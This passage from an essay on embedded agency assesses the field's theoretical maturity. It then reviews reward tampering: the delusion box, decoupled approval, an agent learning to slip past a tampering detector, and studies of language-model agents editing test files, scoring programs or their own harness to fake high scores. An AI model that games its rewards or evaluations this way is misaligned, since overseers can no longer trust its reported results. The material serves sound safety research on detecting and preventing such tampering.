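Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, has a broader idea called coalitional agency, in which the parts do compete and bargain. A prediction market would settle the agent's beliefs, auctions would choose its plans, and votes would set its goals. This is still an informal hypothesis and lacks the definitions a proof would need. The MATS page *Richard Ngo* lists a recent student project that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. If that approach worked, an agent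 could treat its successor as one more part to bargain with.

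## Judging whether the theory has a paradigm

The word "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement that draws researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before it, several schools disagreed about what light is. One thought that objects give off particles, another that objects change the medium between themselves and the eye, and another that the eye sends something out. Each school concentrated on the observations that its own theory explained best. Writers had no shared beliefs to build on, so they kept rebuilding the subject from its foundations and argued with each other as much as they studied light.

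Research on electricity went through the same stage in the early eighteenth century. Some researchers thought electricity was a fluid that could run through conductors. They had trouble explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion, but their belief gave some of them the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win over other researchers, although his theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

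Once a field agrees on such an achievement, *normal science* begins. Researchers stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares this to doing a crossword, where the solver knows the methods, has a reasonable chance of success, and relies mainly on skill. An *exemplar* is a solved problem that other researchers copy. It suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions.

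Kuhn revised part of this account in a postscript to the second edition, where he wrote that even the rival schools of a young science each have a paradigm. A field matures when it acquires a more useful kind, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution, and ensures that clever researchers succeed. Researchers in a mature field need not agree on everything. Chemists in the early nineteenth century accepted the same laws of how elements combine but disagreed, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms exist.

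### What researchers on embedded agency share

Researchers on embedded agency largely agree about their problems. Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the wider field that includes embedded agency. Its *Pre-paradigmatic* accepts that the field lacks a shared paradigm but maintains that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. The literature supports this, since Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies recur in papers that otherwise have little in common. But agreeing on a problem does not make it a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because researchers may not know in advance what would count as a solution. This is hard to know for many of Dovetail's research problems, which it states as finding definitions or removing confusion.

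The schools also share some methods. Nearly all of them prove theorems about idealised agents. Logical induction, bounded inductive rationality and Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds all use something like a market, in which a hypothesis gains or loses influence according to its results. The schools differ much more in their mathematics. Work on tiling began with the logic of provability, infra-Bayesianism uses convex sets of distributions, and the theory of embedded universal agents uses machines that consult oracles.

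The field has no shared standard of success. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by the utility it gets, Kosoy by its regret, and Demski and colleagues by whether it trusts its later self. These standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same device. Wyeth and Hutter value reflective oracles because they put an agent on the same level as the worlds it considers, whereas *Seeking Collaborators* objects that these oracles make trust too easy.

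Logical induction is the best candidate for an exemplar. It raised a new puzzle (how to act on beliefs of this kind), provided a technique for working on it, and set the standard that no efficient trader can exploit the beliefs. Demski's group and Oesterheld's have both built on it. But it solves a problem about belief, not action, and researchers who work on universal agents instead take as their model AIXI, which is a solution for dualistic agents. The examples closest to being shared across the field, such as the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle, are failures that show researchers what to avoid but not how to proceed.

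### Scoring the candidate models

The table scores six candidates against the eight requirements. Space-time embedding is Orseau and Ring's model, embedded universal agents come from Meulemans and colleagues, and updateless tiling refers to Demski and colleagues' theorems on trust.

| Requirement | Space-time embedding | Embedded universal agents | Bounded inductive rationality | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Updateless tiling | Cartesian frames |
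|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation is in the world | Yes: the world computes the agent | No: the world receives only actions | No: a bad test cannot damage the agent | Yes: physics runs the agent's program | No: only outward behavior matters | Partly: an option can be a way of being |
| Less capacity than the world | No: only the designers need beliefs | No: computing power is unlimited | Yes: hypotheses need not model the world | Partly: hypotheses can be loose, but the cost is unknown | No: the agent works everything out | No: the agent has no beliefs |
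| Own universe in the hypothesis class | No: the agent need not have hypotheses | Yes: the conditions require it | No: hypotheses only recommend options | Partly: agents that read each other's code are unsolved | No: the beliefs are simply given | No: the agent has no hypotheses |
| Comparing options | Partly: only the designers compare | Partly: someone must supply how policies are related | Partly: only for choices that recur | Yes: the agent's own action stays open | Partly: someone must supply the counterfactuals | Partly: outcomes are listed, but nothing chooses |
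| Copies and predictors | Yes: the world can contain them | Yes: a universe can link policies | Partly: predictors can make tests misleading | Yes: copies run the same program | Yes: a policy covers what predictors foresee | No: every option meets every environment |
| Changes and successors | No: only the initial program is chosen | No: the policy never changes | No: there are no successors to judge | No: the agent is one fixed program | Partly: it covers only pointless changes | No: there are no grounds for trust |
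| Conflicting parts | No: the bits have no beliefs or goals | No: the policy is a single function | No: hypotheses have no goals | No: the agent is a single program | No: there is one decision rule | Partly: sub-agents have no beliefs or goals |
| Telling good agents from bad | Partly: the ranking rests on the user's beliefs | Yes: by expected reward, as with AIXI | Partly: a pass mark, not a ranking | Partly: there are no regret bounds yet | Partly: the ranking rests on given beliefs | No: it compares options, not choices |

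Some of these scores are debatable. Infra-Bayesian physicalism gets full marks for putting the computation in the world because a universe can stop running the agent's program. But the theory counts a damaged program as a different program, so an agent that a person might call injured is treated as absent. Anyone who wants a theory of gradual damage would score it lower.

No candidate meets the requirement about successors or the one about conflicting parts. Lee and colleagues' theory of combined agents is not in the table because its agents do not act. It would also get only partial credit for conflicting parts, because its parts have preferences but cannot deceive one another.

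Each of the other six requirements is met by at least one candidate, but rarely by the same one. Only bounded inductive rationality fully meets the requirement that the agent have limited capacity, and it fully meets no other requirement. No candidate both puts the agent's computation in the world and keeps the resulting universe in the agent's hypothesis class. The universes of Meulemans and colleagues, for example, do not allow for an environment that changes the policy.

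There are three more pairs of requirements that no candidate meets together. No candidate places the computation in the world and also ranks agents without relying on its user's beliefs. None fully meets the requirements for both comparing options and the hypothesis class, or for both comparing options and ranking agents. AIXI does compare options and rank agents, but only because it is dualistic.

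### Why the theory is immature

This may be because the subproblems depend on one another, an explanation the scores support. Researchers in electricity could neglect repulsion and still build a working Leyden jar, but setting aside one part of embedded agency often removes what made another part difficult. Reflective oracles, for example, help to put an agent into its own hypothesis class, but they also give it so much computing power that the problem of judging a faster successor disappears.

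#### The lack of deciding experiments

Another explanation is that no experiment can show which theory is right. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) reports that he works by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to prove theorems, and that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. He argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that current AI models do not show what he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but have not yet understood it. He compares this to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out before anyone had built a modern computer.

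An anonymous commenter on Altair's post objects that people and current AI models are at least partly agents, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about more powerful agents. For every mathematical model that captures a complex system, a great many similar-looking models don't, and only evidence can separate them. Another commenter replies that thought experiments and mathematics produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The first commenter answers that such theories survived because scientists later tested them.

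The objector seems right about the last stage of research, but may underestimate how much researchers can settle before it. The five-and-ten problem is enough to reject a simple agent that searches for proofs, and Löb's theorem rules out the most direct form of self-trust. A reader pointed out that infra-Bayesian physicalism could not describe an outcome worse than death. This objection counted against the theory without any experiment, and Ogren later removed the principle responsible. Counterexamples like these eliminate theories, but they don't show that a surviving theory describes any real agent, and they carry little weight with a school of researchers who don't accept the example as fair.

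According to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue about the field's prospects, scientists in the physical sciences began with systems that were simple by nature, such as the planets, or that they had made simple, such as planes with very little friction, and expanded their knowledge from there. Toy problems presumably play the same role in embedded agency. But a physicist can add a little friction to the plane and check that the theory still nearly holds. Embedded agency has had few comparable checks, and the existing experiments, such as those of Aryal and colleagues, don't compare rival theories of embedding.

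#### The size of the field

The field is small. *Theory*, an undated web page of research agendas in AI safety, lists 10 papers under agent foundations, 4 under tiling agents, 6 under the learning-theoretic agenda (which includes infra-Bayesianism) and 10 under natural abstractions, the study of concepts that different minds could share. Many of these 30 papers are presumably not about embedding. Altair would like the field to have as many researchers as cosmology or nuclear physics had.

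More researchers would probably speed up the work, but the field's small size does not explain its lack of agreement. If anything, a small group should find it easier to agree. Kuhn thought that scientific communities typically have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer, and that a revolution can take place in a group of fewer than 25.

#### Unstable institutions

MIRI set up the first research programme on these problems and then gave it up. Its *June 2024 Newsletter* announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about whether such work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership considered changing the team's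 focus or sponsoring it financially as an independent group, but decided to part ways. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

The change took time away from research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding. The decision process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. A commenter on the newsletter who was helping the team find a new home reported that the team had not agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda. Another commenter didn't see this as a bad thing, because at this stage individuals should follow their own ideas. ALTER (2024), an organisation in Israel that had reported on infra-Bayesian research among its own activities,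 also announced that it was separating the work more fully, and hoped that ARIA, a new British funding programme, would support mathematical AI research more broadly.

These events cannot have caused the immaturity, because they came too late. MIRI had published its agenda almost ten years earlier, and the field already had no common paradigm while the team was still employed. Even after the team left, not everyone at MIRI thought it had failed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking for himself called the team a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency.

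Research also continued without it. Demski and two co-authors published their theorems on trust in 2025, and he and Richard Ngo now supervise projects through the MATS fellowship. Dovetail also hosts theoretical work. Meulemans and colleagues' work on universal agents and Kosoy and Pathak's work on bandits appeared in 2025 and 2026. Instability may have slowed the field and made it harder to train successors, but entanglement and the lack of tests that could decide between the schools explain much more of why they remain apart.

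### Whether "pre-paradigmatic" is the right word

Kuhn's examples come mostly from the natural sciences, and his terms may not fit a subject closer to mathematics. Altair raises this in a conversation with Elizabeth comparing chaos theory with agent foundations. Elizabeth suggests that a paradigm is a single solution to problems that people had thought were separate, as when Newton explained both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. Altair doubts that agent foundations will get its paradigm by predicting observations. He expects someone to publish a framework that other researchers find convincing as soon as they read it.

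Altair takes the definition of computation as his model. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians had an intuitive idea of an "effective method", a calculation that a person could actually carry out, and they proposed several formal definitions of it. They found Turing's description of a simple machine compelling, and over the next few years they proved that the other definitions were either equivalent to it or narrower. Claude Shannon's definition of information also won people over without predicting any new phenomenon. Elizabeth asks whether agent foundations has started to reduce anyone's confusion, and Altair says that it has not.

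Kuhn's text helps to answer Altair. He left mathematics out of his account of how sciences begin because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory. A mathematical field can therefore have a paradigm in his sense, and the history of computation suggests testing for one by checking whether independent attempts converge. Turing's definition was convincing partly because other attempts to define computation turned out to be equivalent to it. Theories of embedded agency show little convergence so far. Their repeated use of markets is a small sign of it, but nobody has shown that an agent which satisfies one school's criterion must satisfy another's.

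There may also be no formal definition of agency to converge on. The anonymous commenter suspects that computation is a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. In the natural sciences, rival schools eventually disagree about something they can measure, which pushes them to converge. Schools that disagree only about agents nobody can build yet lack that pressure, and each may go on refining its own assumptions indefinitely. Kuhn found it surprising that early disagreements in science ever largely disappear.

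Researchers who fix their definitions too early may spend years finding precise solutions to the wrong problem. The theory of universal AI is arguably an example. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, which gave the theory a central equation and a standard of performance, but Orseau and Ring did not use the theory's tools to put the agent fully inside its environment until 2012. Even a good first paradigm often does not address the questions that later researchers consider fundamental.

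For this reason, some prefer to ask what a paradigm leads to. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes judging a line of research by whether it will lead to better paradigms, as well as by how much progress it allows now. Its author recalls, though unsure of the details, that John Wentworth did not think natural abstractions were a good paradigm, but thought they might produce a better one and that the right one was perhaps three paradigms away. Leading to better paradigms is a sensible aim, but it is hard to use as a test because people can usually tell only afterwards which paradigms were fruitful.

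Commenters on the post add that a paradigm is founded on solved problems, because people who disagree about what a thing is can still agree that someone has made it work. They also say the label "pre-paradigmatic" does harm, since outsiders may take it to mean that researchers sit around confused for years. The word does conflate a lack of agreement with a lack of results. Embedded agency has plenty of theorems but lacks agreement about which matter most.

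### A line of research that resembles normal science

Research on reflective oracles doesn't fit the label "pre-paradigmatic" well, because later work has built on earlier results. In 2015, researchers introduced these oracles, which avoid contradictions by randomising some of their answers. Ten years later, Meulemans and colleagues used such oracles to build their universal agents.

This line of research has much of what Kuhn describes in a paradigm. Its researchers share the puzzle of finding a class of worlds that still contains the agent once the agent has been defined over that class. They also share a tool for solving it, the reflective oracle, and the five conditions that Meulemans and colleagues set are an exact standard for judging a solution. The solution has raised further puzzles, such as how well an approximation would perform and how the agent could safely modify itself. The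 reflective oracle therefore fits the encyclopedia's account of what an exemplar does.

But it is an exemplar for only one school. Researchers on tiling do not accept it as a solution to their problem, and the universal agents built with it fail four of the eight requirements outright. Infra-Bayesian learning theory has an equally good claim to be normal science. Its problem was precise enough that an outsider, GPT-6 Astra, could improve Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound without settling any question about foundations. Kuhn's stages do not quite fit this situation. In his postscript, he says that normal puzzle-solving becomes possible only after a field has matured, but these two schools solve puzzles while the field as a whole still has no agreed foundations.

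Kuhn also thought that a mature paradigm usually comes from one of the rival schools, often one that had concentrated on a narrow part of the subject, as the believers in an electric fluid had concentrated on conduction. Either line of research could therefore still win over the rest. The fluid theory prevailed because it led to the Leyden jar, a device that other researchers could see working and had to explain. Embedded agency has no equivalent yet. For universal agents, it might be a program that runs on an ordinary computer and cooperates with its copies in situations where rival theories predict that it will not.

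## Reviewing technical choices that assume a separate agent

A better theory of embedded agents would not change most of today's engineering. Chess programs would play no better, and proofs about agents that really are separate from their environments would still hold. The theory matters for systems that can affect things their designers treated as fixed, such as the reward signal, the person giving feedback or the computer running a test.

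In *Embedded Curiosities*, the last post of their MIRI series, Demski and Garrabrant worry that the basic concepts of agency do not carry over to embedded agents, and that developers who still rely on those concepts when they build powerful systems will be in a bad position. In most cases, they are not trying to connect a puzzle to a particular failure of AI systems. They don't expect a real system to go wrong by being "too Bayesian", and they don't imagine that anyone will write future AI in second-order logic.

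People can build working agents without a theory of embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant mention that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any theory, and the language-model agents that now edit code and run experiments on ordinary computers owe little to the theory of embedded agency. But being able to build an agent doesn't mean being able to predict what it will do. Evolution is a poor precedent for that, since people came to want many things besides reproduction. The case for the theory is therefore easier to judge by looking at particular technical choices and how they fail.

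### Reward as a signal from outside

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that the agent cannot touch. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, dropped this assumption. They gave agents modelled on AIXI a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, a program $d_t$ for the box and an ordinary action for the world. If the world sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

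$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

An agent that maximises reward programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

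If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. The agent may start much earlier, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box, an honest agent would get the maximum reward and one that tried to cheat would get nothing.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. The first pursues a goal defined by its observations, so it fakes the observations that would show success. The second tries to predict its inputs, so it makes them trivially predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, doesn't use the box constantly, because it can learn nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

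The reward-maximising agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still watch for danger. This matters once the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. The box gives the agent the maximum reward as long as its program keeps running, so the agent only has to protect the program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behavior is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

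Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wants a room to be warm then gains nothing by faking the thermometer reading, because its model still describes a cold room. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This argument seems to dismiss the problem too quickly for an embedded agent, which has to learn its model from observations and store it somewhere in the world, where other things can change it.

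#### REALab and decoupled approval

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated 3D world in which feedback exists only as physical objects. For example, the distance between two blocks may represent the current reward. If the agent pushes one block, it corrupts the next reading, and if it pushes the other, it corrupts every later reading as well. Kumar and colleagues also separate two jobs that reward usually does at once. The true reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the agent cannot influence it. The feedback trains the agent, which can corrupt it:

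$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c\big(S_{t+1},\,K_t,\,\delta(S_t,K_t)\big)$$

Here $K_t$ is a question the agent asks its supervisor, and $\delta(S_t,K_t)$ is the honest answer in state $S_t$. The function $c$ describes how the next state of the world distorts that answer, and $\tilde D_{t+1}$ is what the agent receives.

The same team proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The supervisor rates actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to take the highest-rated action without planning further ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

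Suppose pressing a button adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. The supervisor honestly rates pressing the button at −1 and doing useful work at 1. An agent that always asks about the action it is performing receives 99 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and presses half the time. The extra 100 arrives just as often with questions about working as with questions about pressing, so the average ratings are 51 for working and 49 for pressing, and the agent learns to work.

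The general argument takes one line. After asking about action $k$, the agent changes its policy $\pi$ in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the rating. If tampering adds $c$ to the rating whatever the question was, the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

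The last factor is zero because the action probabilities must still sum to one, so the corruption cancels out on average. The corruption and the question are separate factors only because the agent draws its two actions independently.

In the main experiment, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
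|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent has no reason to tamper, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Beforehand, the detector had caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and got past it in 46% of episodes.

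Most of the improvement came from using approval, and decoupling accounted for the drop from 18% to 6%. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a better supervisor than most people would be. The proof fails if the agent can persuade its supervisor that one particular bad action is good, because the corruption then depends on which action the supervisor is asked about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption, and that no method can learn if the corruption is arbitrary. REALab also embeds only the feedback in its simulated world. The agent's program and random draws stay outside, where no block can hit them.

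#### Tampering by language-model agents

A language-model agent's feedback is often the output of a program in a folder that the agent can edit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, and further training reduced it but did not eliminate it. The reviewers consider the series of tasks artificial and think the main uncertainty is whether models would do this under natural conditions.

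Later studies used more ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares three commercial coding agents on programming problems. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file used to judge its solutions, but all three gamed ambiguous problems far more often than clear ones.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, had agents improve machine-learning models in a folder that also contained the scoring program. They told the agents to improve the score and did not suggest tampering. The agents tried to change the scoring program in about half of the episodes. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the program outside the folder, none of these attempts affected the score, but running time increased by 25–31%. Scripted attacks showed that this protection is incomplete, since a program could still read the test answers during training unless the researchers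 separately blocked access to them.

The figure of one half needs careful interpretation. Atinafu and Cohen counted any change to the scoring program, even a harmless one, as an attempt. They used TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both small and old by 2026 standards. They also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so the figure might reflect one design that always edited the scoring program and another that never did.

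In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid worlds that record both the reward the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. One of them, Tomato Watering, closely resembles the delusion box, because the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in several of these worlds, the gap between the two scores widened.

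The prompts left out the goal, so the models did not know what the designers wanted. In another environment, a boat race, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. A different model scored 48.42 without being told, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure. High scores can also be misleading. In a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, one model scored highly because it mistook the off-switch for an item to collect and walked into it.

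*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studied systems that rewrite their own *harness*, the code that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. One two-line edit replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. A language model audited public records of five systems and reported tampering in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, depending on the system. In the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 tampering edits, some made in the first ten of 80 to 100 iterations.

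These rates are uncertain. In a test with planted examples, the auditing model found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of similar but harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten such harmless edits and errors on them were independent, the auditor would flag at least one about 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues also define tampering without reference to intent, so a careless gap in a record can count. But intent matters little to someone who relies on the score, because keeping the highest scorer will preserve a false score whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

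### One fixed solution and one number

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises three habits of the field. One is that researchers model environments in far more detail than agents. The field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see in full, but it has no standard model of an agent. Learning algorithms such as Q-learning don't provide one, because they describe a procedure an agent might run rather than what an agent is.

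Researchers also tend to treat learning as a search that ends. Every Markov decision process has at least one best policy that never needs to change, so an agent that finds one can stop learning. This approach suits backgammon and Go, but it fails when the world keeps changing or when the agent is too small to store the best policy, as in the big world hypothesis. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as endless adaptation, but they leave open how to measure progress without a solution to compare it with, and whether regret is still a suitable measure. Lewandowski and colleagues propose interactivity as a measure, but an automaton can score highly on it by replaying a recording.

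The third habit is to accept the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function of the usual kind can express someone's preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns time. The completeness axiom requires a definite answer to every comparison, even between justice and happiness or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Another axiom excludes some attitudes to risk. Alternatives to a single reward include several separate rewards, explicit constraints and goals stated in logic.

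These objections also apply to dualistic agents, so a theory of embedded agency would not by itself answer them. Embedding adds a different problem, which concerns the word "receives". Even if a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms, an agent with a delusion box can receive the reward without achieving the goal. A reward function can therefore accurately describe what the designer wants and still be a bad thing for the agent to maximise.

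Despite these criticisms, Abel and colleagues think reinforcement learning is a good candidate for a complete paradigm for the science of intelligent agents, because it covers the whole problem of an agent pursuing goals in an uncertain world. It has some of what embedded agency lacks, such as shared problems that researchers can run on a computer and a common measure of success. But Abel and colleagues want researchers to study the agent as closely as the environment, which does not by itself remove the line between the two. They list the agent–environment boundary and embedded agency among the questions that a standard model of an agent would help researchers study. To make that model non-dualistic, researchers would first have to solve many of the problems that the schools of embedded agency disagree about.

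### Using a predictor only as a starting point

Developers usually train a language-model agent first to predict text and then, through reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that score well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticises the second stage for typically treating the predictor as a "mere initialization". Reinforcement learning makes actions that scored well in the past more likely, but it does not use the model's forecasts of what comes next to choose actions.

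Learning from past experience works badly when other agents are learning at the same time. Suppose two delivery robots choose between two roads every morning, and both get stuck if they choose the same one. Both took the north road yesterday and got stuck, so today both take the south road and get stuck again. Each robot learned correctly from what happened yesterday, but the other robot has since switched roads too. If both robots predicted the other's switch and stayed on the north road instead, they would still get stuck. Their predictions have to be consistent with each other, and Meulemans and colleagues set out to solve this problem. In their model, the agent keeps predicting both its percepts and its own actions, and bases its choices on those predictions.

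Using a predictor this way has a danger of its own, which *Shaking the foundations* (2021) demonstrates with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the box someone opens contains the prize. When this model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it:

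$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac12$$

It becomes certain that it will find the prize, whichever box it picks.

The same kind of inference lets two copies of an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It is valid there because both copies run the same program, whereas the expert's choices matched the prize only because of knowledge that the model lacks. An embedded agent that also considered that it might be an uninformed chooser would correct itself the first time it found a frog, since the expert never finds one, but this would be too late if the agent had only one decision to make.

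Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that prediction followed by reward training has been very effective in mathematics and programming. The rules for a valid proof do not change in response to the learner, so learning from the past is safe. The case for replacing this method elsewhere currently rests on theorems about an ideal agent that no computer can run.

### Diagrams in which decisions come from outside

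A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and what it tries to maximise. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna used such diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward and which designs remove that incentive.

If an agent's action can alter the reward function that will later score the result, the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the reward function to the reward. The agent may therefore gain by altering the function. In one of the safer designs, the agent scores its plans with its current reward function. The path through the later function then no longer leads to anything the agent is maximising, so the agent loses that incentive to alter it.

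In an ordinary influence diagram, the arrows into a decision node represent what the agent knows when it decides. Nothing in the diagram determines the agent's decision rule, and the analyst supplies the best one from outside. The diagram therefore cannot represent a predictor that reads the agent's code, or a copy whose choice must match the agent's own. It also leaves out the heat the agent's thinking produces, unless the analyst adds that separately. The mechanism variables that Kenton and colleagues introduced partly fix these omissions by giving the decision rule its own causes and effects.

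The work on decoupled approval revealed another gap. Uesato and colleagues tested two versions of a Q-learning agent that received the same feedback, only one of which corrected for how often the agent asked about each action. The version with the correction tampered in 12% of episodes, and the other in 19%. A diagram that showed only the agent's feedback and objective would be identical for both. Uesato and colleagues conclude that finding out what an agent will end up maximising requires analysing the learning algorithm itself.

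### Learning what a person wants

Several methods try to learn a person's goals instead of having someone write them down. Uesato and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behavior, typically by assuming that the behavior is nearly optimal for that reward. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine work towards a reward that only the person knows. This approach is attractive because a machine that is uncertain what the person wants has a reason to keep the person's feedback reliable.

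These methods usually assume that the person has a fixed goal and that the machine has a correct model of how the person's behavior reveals it. An assistant that is part of the person's life can make both assumptions false. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gets its user hooked on games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up.

Even an assistant that doesn't try to influence anyone can mistake its own influence for the user's taste. Suppose a user has no preference between games and books and accepts the assistant's suggestion 80% of the time. The assistant believes that the user either prefers games and picks them 80% of the time, or prefers books and picks games 20% of the time. It suggests games ten times, and the user picks games eight times and a book twice. Each game picked multiplies the odds that the user prefers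 games by four, and each book picked divides them by four, so the odds become $4^{8-2}=4096$ to 1 that the user prefers games.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by defining the true reward as the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. This gives researchers a standard for judging an assistant, but the assistant cannot observe that reward. The definition also requires someone to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advice, which changes people's preferences too. Asking the user about actions the assistant isn't taking would help against an influence that raises every rating equally, but not against one that makes the user like games in particular.

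### Treating a test as sealed

Atinafu and Cohen point out that most evaluations of agents assume that the scoring is reliable. This assumption can fail when the agent has access to the test's files, as did the coding agents that edited test files and scoring programs. Locking those files helps, but Atinafu and Cohen do not claim that their own setup is completely sealed. Their log of file access can miss reads by other programs that the agent's code starts, and they did not study escapes through the operating system.

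### Which choices to replace

In the table, "replace" means the assumption already fails in systems people build or plan to build. "Approximation" means the choice works under the stated condition, which someone should check. The last column shows whether each verdict rests on observed failures or is inferred from theory.

| Technical choice | Verdict | Condition for keeping it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
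| Reward arrives from outside | Replace | The agent can influence neither the scoring nor the people who do it | Experiments |
| Tests are sealed | Replace | The agent can neither change the test nor read its answers | Experiments |
| Person and machine are separate, with a known interface | Replace for long-term assistants | Contact is too brief to change what the person wants or how they show it | Inference |
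| Learning ends in one solution | Approximation | The task is stable and the agent can store the solution | Inference |
| One reward expresses the goal | Approximation | The goal satisfies the five axioms and the agent cannot fake the reward | A theorem for the axioms, experiments for faking |
| The predictor is only a starting point | Approximation | Nothing that matters adapts to the agent | Inference |
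| Decisions in diagrams come from outside | Approximation | Only the agent's actions matter, not how it chooses them | Inference |
| Planning in closed games | Unaffected | None beyond the game being closed | Inference |
| Predicting data that the predictor cannot influence | Unaffected | None beyond the lack of influence | Inference |

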